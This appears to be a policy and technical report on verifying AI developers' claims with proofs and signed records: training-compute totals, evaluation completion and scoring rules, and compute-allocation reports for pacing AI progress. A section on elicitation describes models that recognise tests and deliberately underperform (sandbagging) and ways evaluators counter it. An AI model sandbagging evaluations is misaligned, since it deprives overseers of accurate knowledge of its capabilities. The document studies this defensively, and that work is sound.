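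The better solution is to define the total as the result of a published formula applied to committed inputs. The result may differ by a few percent from the number of operations the chips performed, but every developer and verifier would get the same number from the same records, and the parties could allow for the difference when they choose T. The Commission introduced its margin because providers may have to estimate compute before training is complete. After training, the developer knows the model's dimensions and the number of tokens exactly, so the final proof can use the formula and the margin can stay in place for forecasts.

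The exact total also has to fit into the proof system without wrapping around. A total of 10^26 is larger than 2^86, so in a field of about 2^31 elements the programmer has to split the counter over at least three field elements and handle carries between them.

### A running total for a training run

The most detailed proposal for computing such a total inside a proof is from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues (June 2026). Earlier systems convert a model to whole-number arithmetic and prove statements about that version. This design instead proves statements about the floating-point operations the chips actually carried out. It works in five steps.

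1. Before training, the developer writes a machine-readable training specification. It lists every matrix multiplication in a training step with its dimensions, along with the precision, batch size, random seeds and communication between chips. The developer publishes a single hash that covers the specification, the initial weights, the dataset and the declared limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP. The limits are public, but the specification stays secret.
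2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The developer trains on them for one step, starting from the initial weights, and proves that the step followed the specification. This ties the document to a computation that took place.
3. During training, the chips hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step, and the developer publishes the hashes as a chain. Devices on the network separately hash the traffic between machines.
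4. The auditor chose a random seed before training and published a commitment to it. Once the auditor has signed the end of the chain, which fixes the record, the auditor reveals the seed. It determines which steps, layers and individual numbers the developer has to prove.
5. The developer reruns the selected computations and passes the values to a provable virtual machine. The program there checks that the values match the earlier hashes and recalculates the selected entries. Each proof also carries the running total and checks that it is within the declared maximum.

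The hash in the first step has the form

h = H( H(spec) ‖ R(w₀) ‖ R(data) ‖ H(limits) )

where ‖ means that the parts are joined together. R is a Merkle root, a hash built up as a tree, which lets the developer reveal one weight or one training example and show that it belongs to the committed set. In the version without limits, the paper puts the data before the weights, so a standard based on this design would have to settle the order.

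Sampling makes the proof practical, because recalculating every matrix entry for one training step of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 100,000 times as much proving work as checking 4,605 random entries of each matrix. If at least 1% of a matrix's entries are wrong, the probability that a sample of that size misses them all is about 10^-20. Sampling whole steps is much less reliable, so the protocol can detect large-scale cheating but cannot rule out a single false step.

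The developer produces proofs only for sampled steps, so the computation that all other steps add to the running total is calculated from the specification and the number of steps in the chain. The total is therefore the computation that the declared procedure should have used, not a measurement from the chips. The design separately collects evidence that the developer followed the procedure.

### The missing rule for one step

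The running total adds an amount F_step for each training step, but the paper does not specify how to calculate it. The specification contains the necessary dimensions. Multiplying a matrix of m rows and k columns by one of k rows and n columns takes m · k · n multiply-adds, so a natural rule is

F_step = sum of 2 · m · k · n over all matrix multiplications in the step, plus attention

One matrix multiplication in Llama's attention layers has m = 2,048 and k = n = 16,384, so it takes 2mkn, or about 1.1 × 10^12, operations. The backward pass adds two more of the same size, bringing the total to 3.3 × 10^12. A programmer who forgot the factor of 2 would halve the total for the entire run, and none of the auditor's samples would reveal the mistake, because the developer would have followed the specification. Attention also needs an explicit counting rule, because the specification records whether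 tokens attend only to earlier ones, but not whether the count should exclude the unused positions.

Once the parties have settled F_step, an auditor can check a compute total more cheaply than most other claims. A developer who wants to understate it has to use a larger model, more data or more steps than declared. A wider model has weight matrices of the wrong shape, which a single check of the initial weights can reveal. Additional steps show up in the network traffic. Additional data requires more checks the smaller the excess is. If the developer trained on α times the declared data, the chance that Q random checks find at least one undeclared example is

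1 − α^(−Q)

Seven checks are enough to detect a doubling of the data with 99% probability, and 49 are enough to detect an excess of 10%. By the same formula, detecting an excess of 2%, the amount by which the invented project exceeds the threshold, takes 233 checks. An auditor can therefore choose the number of checks based on how precise the claim must be.

### What the running total leaves out

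The design covers only pre-training of dense models, in which every token uses every parameter. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues chose this case because it is the simplest and still accounts for the largest block of training compute. They leave mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training across several data centres to later extensions. The network devices cannot observe traffic between chips inside the same machine.

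Legal totals include more than pre-training. If the invented model is dense, the design could prove its 84 units of pre-training. The proof would leave out the 10 units of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning and the 8 units of synthetic data, which bring the project above 10^26. A developer could truthfully prove a total of 84 against a limit of 100, and a reader who mistook this for the legal total would wrongly conclude that the project was under the limit.

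Reinforcement learning will be the most important extension for compute claims, because the proposed inclusion rule counts both the attempts a model makes and the updates that follow. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest committing to the random seeds behind each attempt so an auditor can reproduce it from the committed weights. They would begin with tasks a fixed program can grade, such as mathematics and coding, because these need no separately trained reward model.

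Until then, a developer could put the remaining jobs into a second, signed list and have the circuit add both parts:

F_proved + F_declared < T

The label should give the two amounts separately, for example "84 units proved, 18 declared". The verifier can then see how much of the total depends on the developer's own records.

### Projected costs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a working proof of concept is about 36 months away, or mid-2029. For a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B with a budget of $100 million, they project the following costs.

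| Item | Projected cost |
|---|---|
| Making the computation exactly repeatable | $1.6–8.2 million |
| Hashing intermediate results during training | $0.5–1.5 million |
| A mix of about 10,600 challenges, large and small | About $326,000 |
| Proof of one complete training step, on 1,024 chips | About $14,000 and 7 hours |
| Checks for a compute total only, ruling out a doubling of the data | $15,000–25,000 |

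Repeatability is the largest item. Rounding makes a floating-point sum depend on the order of the additions, and chips normally add in whatever order is fastest. Fixing the order slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2% in a test with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips. This is the only part of the training-side projection based on a measurement of a full training setup, and it applies to only one way of dividing a model among chips. For another common method, which splits individual matrix multiplications, the existing repeatable settings cut communication speed within a machine by 64% to 89%, and the projection assumes that engineers can write faster software.

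Estimates of the chip time needed for proving are less certain. They assume a speed of a million constraints per second per chip, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say may be optimistic, and an estimated 90 constraints per multiply-add, though the real number could be anywhere from 50 to 150. Honest developers also risk false alarms. Chips occasionally corrupt a value without reporting an error, perhaps 100 to 1,000 times in a run of this size, and an auditor cannot yet tell these errors from deliberate changes.

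The main technical uncertainty is the backward pass. When the paper appeared, nobody had produced a zero-knowledge proof of a complete language model's backward pass in the chips' own floating-point arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues chose a model with only a million parameters as the first target, and they expect to redesign the protocol if they find a fundamental obstacle there.

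## Defining a completed evaluation

Laws and voluntary commitments also depend on tests of the finished model. A sentence such as "we evaluated the model for dangerous chemistry skills" can contain three claims:

- completion: the developer ran the stated tests on the stated model
- result: the model reached a certain score, or stayed below it
- adequacy: the tests were good enough to support a conclusion about risk

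Once the parties have agreed on the details, a circuit can check that a test was completed and what the result was, but it can't settle judgements such as whether the test was adequate. A developer can complete a test and keep the score secret, and a model can score well on a test that measures the wrong skill. A label should therefore state the specific claim, such as "completed test suite 3.1" or "scored below 10% on test suite 3.1".

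### The completion condition

Take a test suite with n items, at each of which the model gets k attempts. W stands for the weights, xᵢ for item i, and zᵢⱼ for the random number used in attempt j at that item. The evaluation is complete when

- C = Com(W; r)
- h = H(suite ‖ protocol)
- yᵢⱼ = Run(W, xᵢ, protocol, zᵢⱼ) for every i and j
- sᵢⱼ = Score(xᵢ, yᵢⱼ) for every i and j
- every record dates from before the deadline

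The commitment C, the hash h, the numbers n and k, and the deadline are public. The weights are secret, and usually the answers yᵢⱼ are too. Without the words "for every i and j", a developer could prove the scores of 300 convenient items and leave out the other 200. The result claim adds that the scores combine to a value v, and that v is above or below a threshold.

The commitment ties the test to one checkpoint, whereas a provider can serve different weights under the same product name. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. It had to leave out Gemini 3.5 Flash because requests for it were by then going to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Compressing a model can also change its score. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The original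 weights scored 58.9%, while a copy compressed to four bits per weight scored between 48.6% and 52.6%. The paper attributes the gap to the compression and to a difference in context size.

The hash h fixes the version of the test suite. Test authors often correct their questions, sometimes extensively. Kelly and colleagues began with 315 groups of related questions. They dropped 64 because too few people solved them, and another 115 after an audit for ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers and variants that had changed the task. A score on the earlier version would not be comparable with one on the final version. If the questions must stay secret, their author can publish the hash and reveal the questions only to an auditor.

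The protocol covers everything else that affects the answers, including the prompts and tools. Llama 3.1 8B scored 58.9% when the prompt contained only the question, but its developer published a score of 66.7% with five worked examples in the prompt. Tools make a proof harder because their responses, such as a web page or a program's output, come from outside the model. The circuit can check what the model did with each response, but it needs a signed record of the response itself.

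Only some of these choices need to be the same for all models. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), separates how a model produces its answers from how evaluators score them. Scoring should always be the same. Prompts and settings should be the same if the aim is to compare models under equal conditions, but may differ if it is to find out what each model can do at its best. A claim specification can therefore fix the scoring rule for everyone and let each developer publish its own prompts.

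Sampling settings control how randomly the model chooses its words and how long it reasons. Kelly and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 91.7% of questions correctly at its highest reasoning effort and 79.3% at low effort, while Gemini 4 Neon did equally well at both. The researchers otherwise used each provider's default settings. A claim specification should state the actual values, since a provider can change its defaults.

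The definition also needs a rule for choosing the random numbers zᵢⱼ. If the developer may choose them and a model solves an item half the time, the developer needs only two tries on average to find a number that makes the model fail. The auditor can prevent this by supplying one seed, from which every zᵢⱼ is calculated, after the developer has committed to the weights. However, a seed alone does not guarantee identical answers. Schnabl and colleagues list a single fixed seed, but three runs of the compressed model on different machine configurations scored 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6%, so one of the three would have failed if the pass mark were 50%.

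The scoring rule is simple for multiple-choice questions. For longer answers, evaluators often use another language model as a judge, and the specification then has to fix the judge's weights, instructions and settings too. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. A second model reviewed the answers marked wrong and classified about 3% of them as possibly correct or defensible. The International Network advises evaluators to compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample. A proof of the result must also cover the judge's computation, or the verifier has to trust whoever ran the judge.

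A circuit has no clock, so checking that a deadline was met requires an independent timestamp. The developer can record C and h in a public log before testing, and a hash of all the records afterwards. If the law requires testing before release, the second entry must predate the release.

### Disclosing every run

A developer that runs the same suite several times can publish the run it likes best, and the proof of that run would still be sound. If a model solves every task with probability 0.11, a single run of 500 tasks has about a 22% chance of scoring below 10%. If the developer runs the suite five times and reports only the lowest score, that chance rises to about 70%.

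The remedy is to register each run before it starts. Each entry contains C, h and a run number. The final claim has to account for every entry, for example by reporting the average of all completed runs. If the developer stops a run early, its entry stays on the register without a result.

Registration does not stop a developer that already has the questions from rehearsing privately. The test's author can prevent this by keeping the questions secret, or by choosing them from a large pool after the developer has committed to the weights. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and kept the other 432 private.

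### A score near a 10% threshold

A developer wants to show that its model solves less than 10% of the 500 tasks in a test of a dangerous skill. The model solves 46 tasks, fails 414, and runs out of time on 40.

| Treatment of the 40 time-outs | Calculation | Score | Below 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 46 / 500 | 9.2% | Yes |
| Leave them out | 46 / 460 | 10.0% | No |
| Run them again, and 4 succeed | 50 / 500 | 10.0% | No |
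| Count them as successes | 86 / 500 | 17.2% | No |

To avoid fractions, a circuit would check whether 10 times the number of successes is less than the number of items counted. If time-outs count as failures, 460 is less than 500, so the verifier accepts the proof. If time-outs are excluded, no valid proof exists, because 460 is not less than 460.

Real tests produce similar gaps. The compressed Llama model scored 51.4% in protected hardware when answers the scoring program could not read counted as wrong, and 57.4% when they were excluded. Schnabl and colleagues also skipped prompts too long for the model's context window, which is another decision about what to count.

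Counting time-outs as failures is cautious when a developer claims that its model has a useful skill, because it makes the claim harder to meet. It makes a claim that the model lacks a dangerous skill easier to meet, and a developer could lower the score just by shortening the time limit. Refusals raise the same problem, because a model that refuses to answer may still have the skill. For claims that a model lacks a skill, the parties could require a fixed number of reruns after technical errors and time-outs, and the use of a version of the model that does not refuse. For either kind of claim, the proof should publish the number of successes, failures, refusals, time-outs and errors, so that any reader can recalculate the score under another rule. These counts reveal little about the model.

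Chance also matters when a result is this close to the threshold. If the 500 items are a random sample from a larger pool of tasks, a score of 9.2% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. To show with 95% confidence that the model would solve less than 10% of the pool, the model could have at most 38 successes, compared with 49 for the claim that it scored below 10% on this test. The specification therefore has to make clear which claim is meant.

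### Any success or every success

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a one in ten billion chance of succeeding all ten times. The claim "The model can do this task" may therefore be reasonable or unreasonable for the same model, depending on the number of attempts and how the scoring rule combines their results.

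Kelly and colleagues grouped their questions in fours, with an original and three variants that require the same reasoning. They used six answers to each question to estimate how often a model would be right on one try, on all four tries at the same question, and on all 16 tries at a group. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on one try but averaged 86% when all 16 had to be right. The table gives the results for five of the 18 models.

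| Model | One try | Four out of four tries | All 16 tries in a group | All 16, if refusals, cut-off answers and technical errors count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 94.7% | 91.8% | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 76.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 67.4% |

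For these models, most of the drop comes from the variants and little from repeating the same question. The gap between the first and last models in the table grows from 6.6 to 29.4 percentage points under the stricter rule. Claude Fable 5.2 also overtakes GPT-6.1 Terra in the last column. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures because a model has no good reason to refuse such harmless questions. That reasoning does not apply to a test of weapons knowledge.

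Nobody can reliably convert a score from one scoring rule to another afterwards. If Gemini 4 Carbon's errors were independent and equally likely on every question, its 95.6% score on one try would fall to 83.5% when all four tries had to be correct. The measured score is 93.8%, because the model gets some questions wrong nearly every time and others almost never. A regulator who later asks about consistency therefore cannot get the answer from a proof that reveals only the average score, unless the developer has kept the committed records and can prove a second statement about them.

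The right rule depends on how the claim will be used. An attacker who can check the answers can try many times and needs only one success, so a claim about dangerous skills should count any success within a realistic number of attempts. A safeguard has to work every time, so a claim about safeguards should require every attempt to pass, including reworded versions of the same request.

### Proving or attesting the result

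*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto et al., 2024) gave the first general design for proving evaluation results in zero knowledge. The developer converts the model into a circuit, runs it on a public dataset and produces one proof per answer. Every proof contains the same hash of the weights. A user who later doubts an answer from the deployed model can ask for another proof and check that the hash matches.

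South and colleagues describe different ways to package these proofs. The developer can publish every proof with the model's answers, so that anyone can calculate other measures, such as whether a face-recognition model makes more errors for some groups of people. Or the developer can add a circuit that checks the proofs and reveals only the final score. This protects the answers from competitors who might train on them, but it hides uneven performance. A regulator who needs results by group has to include them in the relation from the start.

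The design does not prevent a developer from training on the public test questions. It also needs a separate proof for each token the model generates. Scores on programming tests are even harder to prove privately, because the proof would have to cover running the code the model wrote. South and colleagues acknowledge that an attestation is only as useful as the evaluation behind it.

Schnabl and colleagues use hardware attestation instead. The auditor and the developer each send encrypted files to a chip, which runs the test and signs the score along with hashes of the model, the test code and the data. Neither side sees the other's files, so the developer cannot train on the questions. The result goes into a public log, and users can later check that they are using the tested model.

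The prototype could hold only a compressed model, and the protocol lets the developer deploy the full model based on a signed link between the two. Their MMLU scores differ, so a claim should specify which one was tested. The threat model excludes attacks that only interrupt the service, so a developer that controls the machine might stop a test that is going badly. The hardware publishes one attestation when it starts and another with the score. Requiring a result for every start would therefore expose stopped tests, provided the first attestation also identifies the model and the test.

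The outcome proof by Liang and colleagues also prevents rehearsals, because the auditor picks the test sequences last. The score can be the prediction error, the difference in error between two groups of texts (to check fairness), or the error on a single document (where an unusually low value suggests the model memorised it). These scores come from the probabilities the model assigns to given text, so the proof does not cover a model that writes long answers or uses tools. The acceptable range needs calibration for each new task. A developer that fails could commit to a slightly different checkpoint and ask for new sequences, so the register of runs has to include failed attempts with related checkpoints.

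| System | Largest language model tested | Reported cost | Can the developer see the test before fixing the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 parameters | 2,781 seconds per token, with a proving key of 219 gigabytes | Yes |
| Schnabl and colleagues | 8 billion, compressed | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor | No |
| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens, main operations only | No |

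At the 2024 speed, proving one-token answers to 500 questions would take 16 days for a model far smaller than any in commercial use. Proving has since become much cheaper. At the price Solberg reports for Sable, 6.4 cents per 4,096-token request, proving 500 items with ten attempts each would cost about $320. However, those proofs are not zero-knowledge, and a judge model would add to the cost. For protected hardware, Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall from about 48 times to as little as 5 times with graphics processors that support confidential computing.

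For either method, the parties need a format for recording each answer. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* offers one they could adapt, although it concerns a model that scores grant proposals. Each signed record links the original document, the cleaned-up version the model received, the model and scoring instructions, the time and the output. Keeping both versions of the input would also help in tests, because a program that reformats questions can change them by mistake.

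Many important evaluations involve people, and none of these systems covers them. Examples are uplift studies, which measure whether people complete a task better with the model than with a tool such as web search, and red-teaming. A circuit can check signed records of who took part, which checkpoint they used and what the graders decided, but the verifier has to trust the signers that the records match what happened.

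### What the law requires

Article 55(1) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to conduct and document adversarial testing. The European Commission leaves the practical measures to codes of practice. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code's safety and security chapter mainly addresses the four duties in Article 55(1). Signing the code is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers may show compliance in other ways.

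An appendix to that chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. This means the results should be accurate within the test, indicate how the model behaves outside it, and be consistent when the test is repeated under the same conditions. The completion condition directly supports reproducibility because it fixes the data, code and settings. A proof or a signed record could supply part of the evidence for several of the Code of Practice's more specific requirements.

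| Requirement in the code | What a proof or signed record can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time, for example at least 20 business days for most evaluations | When the evaluators had access | How well they used the time |
| Access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards | That the tested checkpoint is the one registered as that version | Whether a version with fewer safeguards exists |
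| Techniques that match the abilities of relevant attackers | The prompts, tools and computation used | Whether a skilled attacker would do better |
| Independent external evaluators, with some exceptions | Who signed the results | Whether the evaluators are independent and competent |
| Documentation for at least 10 years after the model goes on the market | That the stored records match the original hashes | Nothing, if the records survive |

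The appendix sets no number of attempts, scoring rule or treatment of time-outs, so two signatories could both comply and report 9.2% and 10.0% for the same answers. The code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose of assessing or reducing the risk, so a verifier has nothing to calculate. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) likewise object that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice. They report that external evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time.

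One provision makes scoring rules directly relevant to a developer's duties. A provider may skip external evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. Among other conditions, the new model's scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks must all be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. For each benchmark, a circuit could check

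v_new ≤ v_ref + ε

where ε is the margin. The code gives no value for ε. With a reference score of 9.5% and a margin of 0.2 percentage points, the model in the earlier example would qualify if time-outs count as failures but not if the developer leaves them out. Both scores must come from the same test version and protocol, so a developer that wants to use this provision should keep the reference model's weights and records.

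California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A proof that an evaluation was completed could support such a summary, but the law leaves the content of the tests largely to each developer's safety framework.

### Effort, and models that behave differently when tested

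A high score shows that a model has a skill, at least on the items tested, but a low score shows only that the model did not display the skill under this protocol. Better prompts, more reasoning time, suitable tools or some fine-tuning might have brought it out. A careless evaluator can meet the completion condition without trying any of these methods, which are known as elicitation. It is therefore harder to support a claim that a model stays below a threshold than a claim that it exceeds one, yet safety commitments mostly require claims that it stays below.

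Procedure rules can make the effort visible. The International Network asks evaluators who refine their protocol to document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. If the evaluator tries m protocols and commits to all of them, the claim can cover the best score among them:

max(v₁, …, v_m) < T

This stops a developer from publishing the score from its weakest prompt. The developer could still try m weak prompts, so the parties could also set a minimum budget or let an external team choose some of the protocols. With many protocols, the highest score can be partly due to luck. The evaluator can reduce this effect by developing the prompts on one part of the test and calculating the final scores on another.

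A model may also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Cryptography does not protect against this, because the committed weights did produce the wrong answers. The Code of Practice requires signatories to use techniques that minimise this risk, and lists fine-tuning as one way to draw out a model's abilities. An evaluator could train a copy of the model on solved examples of similar tasks and then test the copy. A process proof of the fine-tuning would show that the copy came from the committed checkpoint and how many training steps it took. The claim would be "below 10% even after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on this dataset", which is harder for a sandbagging model to satisfy than a claim based on prompts alone.

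Evaluators can also use realistic tasks, which are harder to recognise as tests, and compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use. These rules will need frequent revision because a published description of a test can end up in the next model's training data. The parties should therefore keep the rules in a separate, dated list, and each claim should cite the version it uses. The parties can then update the elicitation requirements without changing the circuit that counts the answers.

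## Claims that depend on sorting activities or data into categories

A test score counts answers that a scoring rule has already marked right or wrong. Claims about the share of compute spent on making AI more capable, or about material kept out of the training data, need an agreed way to sort jobs or documents before counting them. The circuit only has to add up the labels, so the claim's meaning depends on how they were assigned.

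### Reporting how a company uses its compute

In November 2026, several researchers published plans for "pacing" AI, which means delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that companies should start with regular reports on how they use their compute. A report might separate AI research and development (R&D), safety research and external inference (running models for customers). Outside auditors would check that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims, and that the company isn't using chips they can't see.

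Such reports cover work that a limit on total training compute misses. Lifland argues that if a rule only delays training runs, researchers keep improving the software in the meantime, and progress may jump when training resumes. A cap on R&D compute also slows the experiments behind those improvements. Lifland considers the reports necessary, or at least highly desirable, for other rules too. For example, to enforce a waiting period before a company may use a new model for its own research, an auditor must be able to tell internal jobs from customers' jobs.

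In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) turn the idea into a procedure. The company logs every job with its GPU-hours, chip type, time window and the person or access key responsible. For R&D jobs, the log also holds the code, the datasets, and links to any AI agent that started the job and any further jobs it launched. For inference, the log records the model, the number of tokens and whether the results feed into training. It also includes a transcript unless the company has agreed not to retain the data.

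The company then converts all chips to a common unit, such as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities work, and the company estimates how much compute was idle. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the resulting shares every two weeks and illustrate the format with invented figures.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
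|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, where the traffic feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer traffic that feeds into training counts as capabilities work, so the capabilities share falls from 66% to 20%. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (very rapid AI progress driven by AI itself) by about a year. They say they are not very confident in any given detail of the plan.

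Each report would also describe, for example, 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a share m of the compute labeled non-capabilities really went to capabilities work, the chance that at least one of the 30 projects is mislabeled is

1 − (1 − m)³⁰

The sample has about a 96% chance of including at least one mislabeled item if 10% of items are mislabeled, but only a 45% chance if 2% are. It can expose large-scale mislabeling if an auditor compares the descriptions with the code. A company could describe a capabilities project in the language of safety research, and a reader of the published report would not notice.

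Dean and Larsen consider this basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even under that pressure. The effect on a 15% cap depends on what the 6% is a share of. If it is a share of all the company's compute, a company that reports 15% could be using up to 21%. If it is a share of the reported figure, the company could be using at most 15.9%. A claim specification has to state what the error is a share of.

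### What counts as a capabilities activity

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition for laws or voluntary commitments that restrict this kind of work. They want it to have the following properties:

- Substantially restricting the compute for capabilities activities substantially slows AI progress.
- This remains true when companies adjust or rename their work to avoid the label.
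- Reasonable experts largely agree on how the definition sorts an activity, even if they disagree about how much the activity helps capabilities.

The last property makes the definition usable in a proof, because two engineers can agree on whether a model trained on a batch of synthetic data even if they never agree on how much the data improved the model.

Counting everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity would satisfy all of these conditions. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition because it leaves companies free to use their remaining compute for safety, and because outside access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do. Their exemptions include "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". If disputes over these exemptions became too hard to settle, they would drop one or both and count that work as a capabilities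 activity.

They also accept that any workable definition will mislabel some activities, and they prefer false positives to false negatives. Under a cap, wrongly including an activity affects only that activity. But if the definition wrongly exempts one, companies can move more work into it, so the loophole can grow far beyond the compute the activity used before.

Dean and Larsen also lean towards inclusion. They define capabilities compute as compute with any positive effect on capabilities, even if the work also improves safety. They do not consider the exact boundary very important, as long as companies cannot use exempt internal compute to make large capability gains. That is reasonable for an auditor who reports an error estimate, but a circuit needs an exact boundary, and Dean and Larsen describe theirs in several ways. R&D is exempt if its effects on capabilities are "minimal", and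 internal inference is exempt if it has no "significant" effects. A project with a small effect would count under "any positive effect" but could be exempt under "no significant effects".

Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use very little compute as negligible. This simplifies sorting, but an exemption for small jobs also needs a limit on their combined compute use. A thousand jobs that each use 0.01% of a company's compute add up to 10%, which is two-thirds of a 15% cap.

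### Testing the definition on mixed work

Suppose a company uses 1,000 units of compute in a month and has promised to keep capabilities work below 15%, or 150 units. Everyone agrees that 120 units went to capabilities. The table sorts the disputed jobs under two possible tests: whether the work improved capabilities at all, and whether that was its main purpose.

| Disputed work | Units | Any positive effect | Main purpose |
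|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to refuse harmful requests, which also makes it better at following instructions | 15 | Counts | Exempt |
| Research into a model's internal workings, which also leads to a cheaper training method | 10 | Counts | Exempt |
| Tests for dangerous skills, which engineers also use to choose between training recipes | 10 | Counts | Exempt |
| Serving customers whose conversations later become training data | 20 | Counts | Exempt |
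| Total, with the undisputed 120 units | | 175 (17.5%) | 120 (12.0%) |

The company breaks its promise under one test but keeps it by a wide margin under the other. The main-purpose test is weaker because the company can describe its purposes in a way that keeps it under the cap.

The effects test makes the correct label depend on later events, but the company has to publish its figures within weeks. When the company ran the research into the model's workings, nobody knew that it would lead to a cheaper training method. Read literally, the test would also cover all work for customers, since their payments fund the chips for the next model.

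Both difficulties are smaller if the definition relies on facts that exist when the job runs. A job could count if it updates the weights of a general-purpose model, if its output enters a training set, or if the teams that train models can see its results. Under this rule, the research into the model's workings would count unless the company keeps the findings within a separate safety group. The rule would include some harmless work, which is the error Westover and Sheffield prefer. It would also discourage safety researchers from sharing findings with colleagues who could use them to build safer models.

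A broader objection to over-inclusion is that it makes safety work compete with capabilities work for the same capped compute. The company in the example must cut more than 25 units to comply, and it could do so by dropping the refusal training, the research into the model's workings and the tests for dangerous skills, which together take 35 units. An exemption for narrow safety work protects research that has no direct use in training, but not these mixed jobs.

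Requiring a minimum amount of compute for safety work could protect some of that work. California State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, with such a provision on 7 December 2026. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that a state office could set the minimum from July 2027, alongside a cap on the share of compute used for frontier AI R&D.

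The argument for over-inclusion reverses when a rule sets a minimum for safety work instead of a cap on capabilities work. Under a cap, the dangerous mistake is to label capabilities work as safety work, which exempts it. Under a minimum, the same mistake lets a company meet its safety duty with work it wanted to do anyway, and a broad definition of safety makes this easy. The parties can address both problems with three labels: capabilities, safety and mixed. Mixed work would count towards the cap but not towards the minimum. Refusal training, as mixed work, would still use some of the capped compute, so a regulator who wanted to protect it would need a separate minimum for mixed safety work or a slightly higher cap.

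### Problems with measuring a share

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, objects that nobody knows what pacing means or how to implement it, so its opponents attack measures that its supporters do not want. The allocation proposals partly answer this objection by specifying what a company would count. But they use a share as the measure, which can change even when the capabilities work does not.

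*RTFB*, Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on the Californian bills, reports that the commentator Roon is worried about fractional compute caps. One weakness is that a cap on the share moves compute away from R&D at any given time but does not fix the amount of R&D in a growing company. In the example, a 15% cap on 1,000 total units allows 150 units of capabilities work. If the company adds 500 units to serve customers, the cap allows 225. To fix the amount of R&D, the parties would also need a limit in absolute units.

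Whether idle chips count toward the total can also decide the result. If 70 of the 1,000 units are idle and 145 go to capabilities work, the share is 14.5% of all compute but 15.6% of the compute in use.

Companies have still more discretion when they convert between types of chip. Lifland and colleagues criticise SB 27 because it counts operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them. Suppose a company owns 600 older chips and 200 newer ones, and runs all its capabilities work on 150 of the older chips. If a newer chip counts as three older ones, based on peak speed, the capabilities share is 150/1,200, or 12.5%. If it counts as one and a half, based on its speed in practice, the share is 150/900, or 16.7%. Dean and Larsen would have companies publish the conversion ratios they choose, but a common table would set the same ratios for every company.

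False negatives are dangerous, as Lifland and colleagues' chief concern about the bill's scope shows. The cap would apply only to work on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so a company could do its research with smaller models and leave that work out of the total. Start-ups could also use a large developer's models for AI research that does not count towards the developer's cap, and the developer might then obtain the results. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption for smaller models.

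The bill does not yet give a percentage for the cap. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, developers would publish monthly reports that divide compute between risk mitigation, R&D and serving customers. Lifland and colleagues note that the cap would start on 1 April 2027, but the bill would not require independent verification of these reports until October 2028. For the 18 months in between, compliance would depend on how each developer sorted its own compute.

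### Proving a claim about training data

A company may run thousands of jobs in a month, but a training set can contain billions of documents, too many for people to sort. The circuit in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design therefore runs a public classifier on a random sample of the documents.

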